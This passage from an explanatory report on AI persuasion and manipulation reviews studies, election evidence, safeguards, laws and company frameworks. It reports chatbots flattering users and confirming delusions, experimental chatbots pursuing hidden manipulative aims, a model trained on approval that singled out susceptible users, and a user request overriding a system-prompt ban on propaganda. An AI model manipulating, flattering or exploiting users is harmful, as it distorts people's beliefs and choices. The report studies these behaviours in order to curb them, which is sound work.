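The number of cases cannot settle the matter either. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so some of them would have killed themselves anyway, and people in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. But a chatbot could also help most lonely users and still be disastrous for a few, and an average would hide those few. Conversation logs are better evidence because they show what the chatbot wrote when someone was in danger. They can establish that a reply was dangerous even when nobody can prove what would have happened without it.

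### Advertising inside the conversation

Bengio and colleagues report that companies have begun to place sponsored content in chatbot conversations and to use AI sales agents on their websites. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and not let them influence its recommendations.

Separating advertisements from answers matters a great deal if the experiment with sponsored books is a guide, because its chatbot changed people's choices mainly when instructed to promote certain titles. If Ruth sees a bank's advertisement beneath a neutral answer about savings, she can ignore it. If the bank paid to change the answer itself, she would probably not notice. The experiment measured what a seller could do, however, and is not evidence that any company sells its answers. To check, an outsider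 would have to compare recommendations with and without a paying sponsor, which is difficult when answers vary from one user to the next.

Customers can also use AI to influence companies' staff or systems. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that complaints written with AI were nine percentage points more likely to win compensation than those written by people. This is one of the few effects measured outside an experiment.

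### What happens in real conversations

Private conversations are the hardest to study, and the companies that hold them are best placed to do it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used software that classifies conversations and summarises groups of them, so nobody had to read individual users' messages.

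They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as a conversation making someone's beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less her own, or her actions less consistent with her values. Since a transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, they mainly measured the potential for each effect, on a scale from none to severe. They looked separately for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

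| Kind of harm | Example of severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgments | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | None found |
| Distorted actions | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076%, or about one conversation in 1,300. The other two each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if the 0.076% rate applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorted beliefs.

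The rate varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. In software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use, the figure was below 1%. A company that reported only the overall rate would therefore understate the risk for people asking about their relationships.

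Claude distorted beliefs more often by agreeing too strongly with what users already thought than by inventing facts, which it rarely did. For example, it treated a technical glitch as proof that someone was spying on the user. In other conversations, it wrote complete romantic messages for users, some of whom later regretted sending them and said things like "it wasn't me". Users often sought this kind of help and built on it, unlike in a sales pitch. Much of it would not be manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition, because nobody was secretly exploiting a weakness. It looks more like the unintended harm that Williams and colleagues produced by training on approval. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

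The proportion of such conversations in the rated set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New versions of Claude appeared around then, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

The researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. The figures for severe potential could be too high or too low. Another version of Claude classified the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. It could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones, and severe cases are so rare that a few such errors could noticeably change their rate. The study also has no comparison group, so its rates describe what happened in conversations with Claude, not how much worse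 off Claude left people. Someone who believes that her colleagues are plotting against her, for example, might have found encouragement on a forum instead.

### The midterms of November 2026

The American midterm elections tested the fears about politics on a larger scale, with much more documented use of AI than before. According to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an article by China's state news agency, Xinhua, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 AI-generated political advertisements by October, worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 campaign. The project thinks it missed some. In *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, Bayar (2026) describes campaigns using chatbots to talk with voters and warns that a chatbot may make promises its candidate does not support. But spending does not measure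 whether the advertisements worked, and a campaign may use AI for an advertisement it would otherwise have made with actors.

Few American adults used a chatbot for information about the election. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% had done so. In a survey that Xinhua cites, about two in five people had received election details from an AI summary in search results. The second figure is higher, probably because summaries appear whether or not anyone asks for them.

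People who consulted chatbots about politics mostly wanted facts, such as the date of an election, and seldom asked whom to vote for. Bode and Groome report that answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate about 92 to 95% of the time, and less often in Spanish than in English or Chinese. A wrong answer could prevent someone from casting a valid vote without changing their opinion of any candidate. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests in which popular chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about topics such as rigged voting machines, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

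A chatbot can spread propaganda without being asked to write it. On 20 October, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account. Researchers linked it to the Russian group Storm-1516. The next morning, when no authoritative rebuttal yet existed, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to testers who asked about it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

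The article argues that chatbots gave the claim the authority of an answer and helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The point about authority is plausible, since people may trust a direct answer more than an anonymous video. No figures support the point about reach, because nobody outside Google and Microsoft knows how many voters asked the chatbots. The 850,000 views are evidence that people saw the video, but they do not show how many of those people lived in Texas, believed it or changed their vote.

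Simon and Altay concluded that AI had mattered much less in the 2024 elections than familiar influences had. The evidence from 2026 documents far more use of AI, but it includes no measurement of votes that could show whether their conclusion holds for the midterms.

### Why a missing effect is weak evidence

An effect too small to see in any one person can still decide an election. Suppose a million people vote, 8% of them have consulted a chatbot, and it moves 2% of those users from one candidate to the other. Those 1,600 switches would change the margin by 3,200 votes, or 0.32 percentage points. If the candidate who gained them won by 3,000 votes, the chatbot would have decided the election, but an ordinary poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about three points, would not reliably detect the shift. A randomised trial would need about 20,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting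 a two-point difference between users and a control group.

Exposure to persuasion by chatbots is also harder to measure than exposure to television advertisements, which anyone can record and count, as the Wesleyan Media Project does. Each chatbot user sees different text, and only the company has all of it. Outside researchers rely on collections such as WildChat, for which people donated their conversations with ChatGPT, and these donors may not be typical users. The companies can study far more conversations, but they choose what to examine and publish, and they could lose customers over an unwelcome result.

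The same gaps are not evidence of a large hidden effect either. Scarce attention and competing views can limit persuasion outside an experiment, and Bengio and colleagues point out that people there also have more to lose by changing their minds about something that affects their lives. If chatbots regularly moved a tenth of all voters towards one party, polls and election results would probably show something unusual, even if nobody could immediately identify the cause. The lack of any such sign is reasonable evidence against the most dramatic predictions, but little evidence for or against effects of a percentage point or less.

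Companies already test new versions of a chatbot on small groups of users to see which one people like. They could reduce the uncertainty by using random assignment to find out whether a version changes what people believe or makes them more dependent on the chatbot. But asking users for consent might change how they behave, and experimenting without it would repeat what the Zurich researchers did on Reddit.

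## Which safeguards in models and products work

In large experiments, warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them has cut its influence by about half. Telling them only that they are talking to an AI has made no measurable difference. Safeguards inside the model are harder to judge, because researchers usually test what the model writes rather than how it affects readers. Software that detects manipulation raises many false alarms, partly because people often disagree about which messages are manipulative.

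### Instructions to the model

The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction in the system prompt. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest telling a model to avoid particular tactics, write in an academic style or take the role of a neutral news reporter. They warn that such instructions can fail unpredictably, and that developers may struggle to find out why.

Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, showed how easily a user can override an instruction in the system prompt. They used the system prompt to tell GPT-4o to be factual and not to produce propaganda. When they asked it for propaganda articles, their detection software classified 99% of the results as propaganda, the same share as without the instruction. This was a severe test of a 2024 model, since the user openly asked for what the model had been told not to produce.

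Instructions against lying have worked better. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it lost more than half of its power to promote conspiracy theories but little of its power to debunk them. But a chatbot can manipulate people without lying. Akbulut and colleagues banned one of their chatbots from deceiving anyone, and it still used cues such as appeals to fear and guilt while pursuing its hidden goal. In tests with simulated people, the same model rarely used these cues when the researchers asked it only to help. So Ruth's bank would probably protect her better by removing the sales target from its system prompt than by banning deception there.

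### Training

A fraudster can leave out an instruction, so developers also try to build restrictions into the model's weights. Jose and colleagues paired propaganda articles with plainly written ones that made the same point, and used the pairs to train a version of Meta's Llama in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the plain articles. Direct preference optimisation made the plain article in each pair more likely and the propaganda less likely. A method called ORPO combined the two in one step. All three significantly reduced the propaganda the model wrote on request, and ORPO reduced it most. However, the results were scored with the same detection software, so a model that had only learned to avoid the wording the software flagged would also have scored well.

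Rewarding honesty in conversation is harder, because someone has to recognise dishonesty before they can penalise it. Human raters may miss or even reward it, and the AI filter that Williams and colleagues tried missed the subtler cases. Researchers have also tried to build lie detectors from a model's internal activity, but El-Sayed and colleagues wrote in 2024 that these had serious limitations. They also mention the "Waluigi effect", the idea that training a model to avoid a behaviour may make that behaviour easier to provoke with the right prompt, but leave open how far the effect exists.

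Another kind of training protects models from persuasion. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, began with 9,566 records of human behaviour, to which GPT-4o added reasoning about how people with different personalities resist persuasion. They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models on these, then used reinforcement learning. Another model tried to change the Qwen model's position, and the Qwen model earned more reward the less its position moved. Afterwards, eight persuading models shifted the smaller Qwen model's opinions 62% less on average and the larger one's 49% less, without any loss of general ability. (The eight separate results for the smaller model imply a reduction of about 60%.)

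Rewarding a model for resisting persuasion helps people only indirectly. If Ruth sent an AI assistant to negotiate with her bank's chatbot, she would want one that the bank could not persuade to give in. But because the training rewards holding firm rather than being right, a chatbot trained this way might defend a mistake against Ruth's sound objection, much as GPT-4 tended to keep its conclusions when consultants challenged them.

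### Detecting manipulation automatically

A classifier learns to sort text by training on examples that people have labelled. El-Sayed and colleagues describe methods that use between 100 and 10,000 examples, and one that worked well with only 80. Developers can also give a general language model a definition of manipulation and ask it to classify each message, which is quicker than training a classifier but easier to fool.

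Jose and colleagues trained their propaganda detector on 844 news articles. In tests, 98% of the articles it flagged were propaganda, and it found 98% of the propaganda articles. Separate classifiers for six techniques, such as name-calling and appeals to fear, reached just over 80% on both measures. The researchers excluded one technique, casting doubt on someone's credibility, from their analysis because its classifier agreed too little with human experts.

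People disagree about subtle cases of manipulation. Experts agreed closely on whether a whole article was propaganda. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, also found good agreement about chatbot replies they had scripted to contain obvious tactics, such as hollow flattery. Agreement was much lower in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* by Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), whose chatbot manipulated people more subtly. It was lower still in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), in which people read transcripts of AI systems influencing one another. In the table, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

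| What people judged | Agreement between them |
|---|---|
| Whether a news article was propaganda | 0.86 |
| Whether a reply contained one of the obvious, scripted tactics | 0.78 |
| Replies from the subtler chatbot | 0.35–0.49 |
| Transcripts of AI systems influencing one another | 0.14–0.27 |

When people disagree this much, nobody can say with confidence what a classifier's correct answer is. Smith and colleagues used a language model as a classifier, and it agreed with their own labels barely more than chance would predict (0.01–0.11). Some researchers avoid the problem by discarding disputed examples. *CLAIM* (2025) presents 1,063 courtroom dialogues. Its compilers tried to keep only those on which most labellers agreed. This makes the training data cleaner, but a classifier tested on such a collection is tested on few of the borderline cases it would face in use, so its score may overstate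 how well it would perform.

Like the AI judges used in benchmarks, even a fairly accurate classifier performs poorly when manipulation is rare. Suppose a company checks a million messages, of which 1% are manipulative, and its classifier detects 90% of those but raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. It would correctly flag 9,000 messages and wrongly flag 49,500.

| | Manipulative | Innocent | Total |
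|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 15% of the flags are correct. If the company blocked every flagged message, it would block more than five innocent ones for each manipulative one, and 1,000 manipulative messages would still get through.

These assumed error rates may be too optimistic. Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared nine models as classifiers and chose the best, which classified about 92% of 90 test replies correctly. In their experiment, each person received 28 replies, ten of them scripted to be manipulative. On average, the classifier flagged 8.7 of those ten (about 87%) and 4.4 of the other 18 (about 25%). Some of the flags on the other 18 may have been correct, because the chatbot did not always follow the script, but people who checked a sample found manipulation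 in only 2% of the replies that were not meant to be manipulative. At these rates, the classifier would correctly flag about 8,700 of the million messages and wrongly flag about 243,000.

A classifier this unreliable can still be useful when its mistakes do little harm. A company could use it to compare two versions of a chatbot, to choose conversations for people to review, or to decide when to show users a notice they can ignore.

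### What a label has to tell people

Several governments require companies to disclose that a text or chatbot is AI, but people are persuaded just as much when they know. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The labels made no clear difference to this effect, to how accurate people thought the message was, or to whether they would share it.

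Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. The results may conflict because researchers measured different things. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message do not always match its effect on their opinions.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in live conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign.

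| What people saw | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A card and banner saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim | 6.3 |

People learned almost nothing from the plain label, since at least 98% of every group knew they were talking to an AI. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the label also made no difference in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, where only 31% of people who saw no label guessed that an AI had written the message. A reader has little reason to doubt a message's facts just because a machine wrote it, but if she knows that the machine's owner wants to change her mind, she has a reason to look for what the message leaves out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure covered the chatbot's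 aim, its method and the order to conceal both, so they can't tell which of these mattered most.

Disclosing a motive doesn't always help. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not clearly reduce the share of people who chose a sponsored title.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people something very similar to Tarsney's proposed record of the prompt. A provenance record that shows only that a model wrote the text would probably protect readers less, although an investigator could use it to trace a campaign. Gallegos and colleagues mention watermarking, which hides a detectable pattern in a model's choice of words, as a way to keep such information attached to a text. But a campaign could publish harmless instructions and use different ones, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit.

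### Warnings before and during a conversation

A general warning can reduce AI persuasion, even without information about the particular chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation with a chatbot, some participants read a few sentences explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that a model may then emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in their opinions by 48% (confidence interval 37–60%), or about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no clear additional benefit. People's general trust in AI did not clearly fall.

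Everyone who got this warning read it just before one conversation. If a chatbot showed it every day, people might stop noticing it, as they do with other repeated warnings.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared advance briefings with warnings that appear during a conversation. They had GPT-4o help 150 Americans plan a trip to Paris and prepare a presentation, and instructed it to use a manipulative tactic at ten points. In two of the groups, an animated dog beside the chat barked when a classifier detected a tactic.

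| Safeguard (30 people in each group) | Suggestions that people followed after a tactic | Clearly different from no safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | – |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | No |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a manipulative message | 59.3% | No |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% | Yes |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | No |

The chatbot praised a hotel that was rated lower and cost more than its neighbour. Half of the people without a safeguard chose it, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissable warning. The groups were too small to rule out that briefings work, and the much larger experiments by Orchinik and Rand suggest that warning people in advance helps. Some people may also have been wrong to resist the chatbot, since the suggestion it made after flattering them was an ordinary one.

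The dismissable warning changed people's choices without making them report more manipulation. Across the experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, although a button for doing so was always available. Participants followed 77% of the suggestions that came with flattery and flagged only 4% of the flattering messages. Asking users whether they noticed manipulation is therefore a poor way to test a safeguard.

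Smith and colleagues achieved the largest reduction in a chatbot's influence on people's beliefs. They gave 488 people a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, the DISARM interface tagged suspicious replies for this group, who could open a tag to read which phrase was manipulative, how the tactic worked and what aim it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people without the interface.

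However, DISARM did not have to detect anything. The researchers made the chatbot choose its tactic and aim in a private plan before each reply, and the interface took its tags from that plan. This let them test the warnings without classifier errors, but Ruth's browser could not read the private plans of her bank's chatbot. The 78% is best read as what warnings might achieve if someone solved the detection problem. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the tags from that of the general notice, which resembles the warning that Orchinik and Rand tested.

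### Plainer, slower and more forgetful chatbots

Other safeguards change the product so that it has less influence. Since human traits can make a chatbot more persuasive, a developer might remove its name, its simulated feelings and its claims to have memories. *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, Zinke-Wehlmann's review of 28 publications, suggests that people may find a less human-like chatbot harder or less pleasant to use. Leaving the traits in and trusting people to notice them seems a weak alternative. Participants in the AI Watchdog experiment flagged claims to human experience more often than any other tactic, but still followed 73% of the suggestions that came with them.

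A Socratic chatbot would help people reason instead of giving them a conclusion. *Rage against the authority machines* describes an adviser on moral questions that would supply facts, clarify terms, and point out biases and inconsistencies. *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* reports a test of a simpler design, in which the chatbot ended its answers by hinting at something the person might want to ask about. People who used it put more effort into forming an opinion and considered more perspectives than people who used a plain chatbot. A chatbot that added further explanation from a single perspective did not have this effect. The test measured the quality of people's thinking, not manipulation, though someone who considers more perspectives should be harder to mislead by omission.

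*Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?* argues that chatbots that make recommendations should question people about their preferences, because people can answer ordinary questions out of habit. Such questioning is a form of friction, which means deliberately making a decision slower or harder. The evidence on friction is mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which briefly blocking a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. They also cite an experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, in which three kinds of friction failed to reduce the bias caused by an AI's recommendations. In their own experiment, having to write a reply brought no clear benefit. Making Ruth wait a night before buying the bond would work differently, because she could use the time to ask a friend or read the terms.

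Limits on memory and profiling would keep information about people's weaknesses from a chatbot. In political conversations this might achieve little, since personal information added very little to a model's effect in the largest experiments, and the chatbot that Smith and colleagues used was not personalised. The case for limits is stronger where a few people are unusually vulnerable. The model that Williams and colleagues trained identified susceptible users by their background details. Without those details, it could have identified them only after they revealed the same things in conversation. But limits on memory can also cause harm, because a chatbot that does not remember a user's eating disorder may help her count calories.

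### Honest persuasion and protective assistants

A warning can weaken good advice along with bad. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning would make people less willing to listen to a chatbot that debunks conspiracy theories. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosure made people judge the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it. An honest health campaign that published its instructions might face the same reaction, while a dishonest rival that published nothing would avoid it. This gives campaigns a reason to hide their aims unless all of them have to disclose.

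Researchers would have to test a warning on people who then talk to either an accurate chatbot or a misleading one to learn whether it makes them more discerning or just more stubborn. Research on older media, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues review, is somewhat encouraging. An analysis of 33 experiments found that exposing people to weakened forms of misinformation helped them tell reliable from unreliable material without making them distrust everything. But in another set of experiments, people who learned to recognise emotional manipulation became no better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments is more selective than any warning because it mainly weakens the side that lacks evidence, but it works only if whoever controls the model wants it to be truthful.

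Assistants that check what other AI systems write also influence people, which raises a further difficulty. *Rage against the authority machines* reports a proposal to treat a Socratic adviser's contributions as "Socratic nudges". *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* describes an assistant that aims only to improve people's arguments and learns from experience how to do so. It might learn that people become more precise if it follows their reasoning to the end instead of correcting their mistakes. The article treats this as acceptable, but on Susser and colleagues' view it could be a problem, because the assistant would be steering people by a method it had not disclosed.

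Poonsiriwong and colleagues tried to limit their own assistant's influence on users. It runs separately from the chatbot so that the chatbot's maker does not judge its own product, and a future version might run on the user's device to keep conversations private. The assistant names a suspected manipulation tactic and asks a question, without telling users what to choose. But a well-timed question can steer someone as much as advice can. The researchers also cite an experiment on live fact-checking in which a faulty monitor turned people away from accurate information.

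People may also find it hard to tell when a protective assistant is wrong. When Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of DISARM, none rejected a tag outright. Those tags came from the chatbot's own plan, so they were probably right. But a product that relied on a classifier would show many false ones. If Ruth's bank supplied the assistant, the bank would also have a reason to flag a rival's chatbot more often than its own.

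## What laws and company rules forbid

Most safeguards against manipulation are voluntary for companies. Laws can require them, but the best-known law, the European Union's ban on manipulation by AI, applies only when the manipulation is likely to cause significant harm. The instructions companies write for their own models go further by forbidding unfair methods even when nobody is worse off, but outsiders have little power to enforce those instructions.

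### The two bans in the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned manipulative techniques (Article 5(1)(a)) and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities (Article 5(1)(b)). Both bans apply to companies that sell an AI system and to those that use one. National authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

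A system breaks the first ban only if it meets four conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially.
3. It does this by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

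The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but the second condition can be met by either an aim or an effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 recognize that systems can pick up manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback. A chatbot that learned flattery from users' ratings could therefore, in principle, break the law. On the question of intent, the EU agrees with Tarsney and Klenk rather than with Susser and colleagues.

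The second ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. It requires material distortion and significant harm, but no particular technique. A chatbot that sought out people deep in debt and talked them into ruinous loans might break it without lying. Gullibility alone does not count, so the susceptible 2% whom the model learned to single out in the experiment by Williams and colleagues would have to rely mainly on the first ban, unless their gullibility came from something like old age.

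### One case that is caught and one that escapes

Suppose Ruth lives in Dublin and has €10,000 in savings. In the first case, a company's chatbot sells her a risky investment scheme, and in the second, her bank's chatbot sells her the five-year bond.

| Condition | The investment scheme | The savings bond |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The chatbot claims that the state insures the scheme and invents a deadline of midnight. | The chatbot writes that a caring mother would not leave her savings idle, and leaves out the penalty for early withdrawal. |
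| Distorted behaviour | Ruth moves all her savings that evening. | Ruth buys the bond. |
| Impaired decision | She would have refused if she had known the truth or had time to check. | She would have kept her easy-access account if she had known about the penalty. |
| Significant harm | She loses nearly everything. | She pays €200 to withdraw money for a new roof. |
| Likely verdict | Banned | Not banned |

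The bond case falls outside the ban only because of the last condition, significant harm. Under the Commission's guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on factors such as how severe and reversible it is and how vulnerable the victims are. A €200 penalty probably isn't significant. The bank might still be breaking the EU's older consumer law, which forbids traders to leave out information that a customer needs and doesn't require significant harm.

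The guidelines also give examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm, some of which the law firm Arthur Cox lists. One is a companion app designed to be more engaging without manipulative or deceptive practices. Another uses subliminal techniques to encourage people to quit smoking. Susser and colleagues would object to the second because it hides its influence from the person it is meant to help, but the Act does not ban it, since that person ends up healthier.

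Companion app replies that pressure users to stay are harder to classify. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective of these extended conversations by less than 90 seconds, which is hardly significant harm. But the Act's preamble includes harm that accumulates over time, so a regulator could argue that an app significantly harmed a user who spent years unable to leave it.

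The third condition requires a regulator to know what someone would have done without the technique. Nobody can establish that for one customer, but a randomised trial can estimate the effect across many. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, which was such a trial, most of the people who chose a sponsored title after talking to the persuasive chatbot would probably have chosen differently without it. A regulator could run a similar trial on a bank's chatbot if the bank had to hand over the chatbot's instructions.

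The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 were meant mainly to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and left the wording of both bans unchanged. Regulators can also use other laws against the same products. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million for processing personal data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages, not for manipulating them.

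### Duties on the largest models, and labels

The makers of the most capable general-purpose models have further duties under the Act, because their models could harm a whole society. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how they can meet these duties. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, so a company may comply in another way. The society-wide dangers it covers include the strategic distortion of the beliefs and behavior of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

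Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that companies following the code must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The others are loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A company has to estimate how likely and severe each risk is, and keep reducing and reassessing any unacceptable risk until it is acceptable. Ruth's bond would not matter in this assessment, but a model that could talk a million savers into bad investments might.

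Since August 2026 the Act has also required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Neither rule requires a company to disclose what its chatbot is meant to achieve, and in the experiments, labels without this information had no measurable effect on persuasion.

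### Chatbot laws in the United States and China

Since 2019, California law has forbidden using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. A company that clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this law, whatever the bot then says.

Newer state laws regulate companion chatbots, partly in response to the deaths of teenagers who had confided in them. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that the companion is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that they should take a break and are not talking to a person. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

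An early draft of the California bill also dealt with unpredictable rewards, which can keep people coming back as a slot machine does. Legislators removed that provision, which was the closest the bill came to a rule against manipulation. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for responding to suicide risk and regular reminders that the companion is not human. It requires these reminders for adults too.

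Utah has gone further for chatbots that offer mental health support. These chatbots may not advertise a product in conversation unless they identify the advertisement and disclose the sponsor, and their operators may not use what people write to choose which advertisements they see. This limits one of the most worrying uses of personalisation, in which a company learns about someone's distress and uses it to sell them something.

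The draft rules on human-like AI that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 were more direct. They prohibited emotional manipulation, as well as misleading users or setting "emotional traps" to push them into unreasonable decisions. Providers could not make it a design goal to replace users' social lives or get them addicted. They had to let users leave easily, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Replies like those De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps would clearly have risked breaking these rules, which did not require proof of significant harm.

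### When companies count manipulation as a severe risk

Large AI companies publish frameworks that describe the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have disagreed about whether persuasion should be one of those abilities.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to the point where one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. The company would then need a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model to the public. It has developed tests for this purpose, including the experiments by Akbulut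 and colleagues.

The threshold is exploratory, and Google DeepMind expects it may change substantially. The company recommends only moderate security against theft for a model that reaches it, because manipulation causes harm more slowly than other threats and society can defend itself. For biological and chemical weapons, the company also tracks a lower level of ability, which could lead to significant but not severe harm. It has no such level for manipulation. It also treats manipulation as a form of misuse, so the threshold is better suited to deliberate propaganda than to flattery that a chatbot learned by accident.

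Google DeepMind itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold and, if so, whether the risk remaining after protections is acceptable. In judging that risk, it may consider whether rivals have already released equally capable models with weaker protections, since its own release would then add less risk. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes several of the changes but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

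OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025, after tracking it since the first version. The company now tracks an ability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its risks need society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with them by using its Model Spec, banning the use of its products for political campaigning, and investigating misuse.

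OpenAI did not explain which of the criteria persuasion fails. It may fail on severity, because a stolen election need not kill anyone. The effect of a single conversation also mostly fades within months, which suggests that the harm is neither immediate nor irremediable. Measurability is probably not the problem, since researchers have measured persuasion in tens of thousands of people. Barnes describes a slower danger, in which ideologies become so entrenched that people can no longer reconsider them. That would be very hard to remedy, but nobody has shown that it is plausible enough to meet the first criterion.

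In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi criticized the decision because persuasion had not even become a "research category", OpenAI's label for dangers that need more study before the company can track them. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

Regulators then led OpenAI to address manipulation again. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with the EU's code and with a Californian law on advanced models. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, alongside the code's three other risks. OpenAI describes three tiers of rising danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, for which it argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing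 beforehand.

That argument is reasonable for influence campaigns, whose success depends largely on who spreads the material, but weaker for manipulation by the model itself. OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o without testing it for sycophancy and added a test afterwards, so it has already accepted that some of these problems are better caught early. It is also hard to see how a company can decide that a risk is acceptable, as the code requires, without some scale to measure it.

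### What companies tell their models

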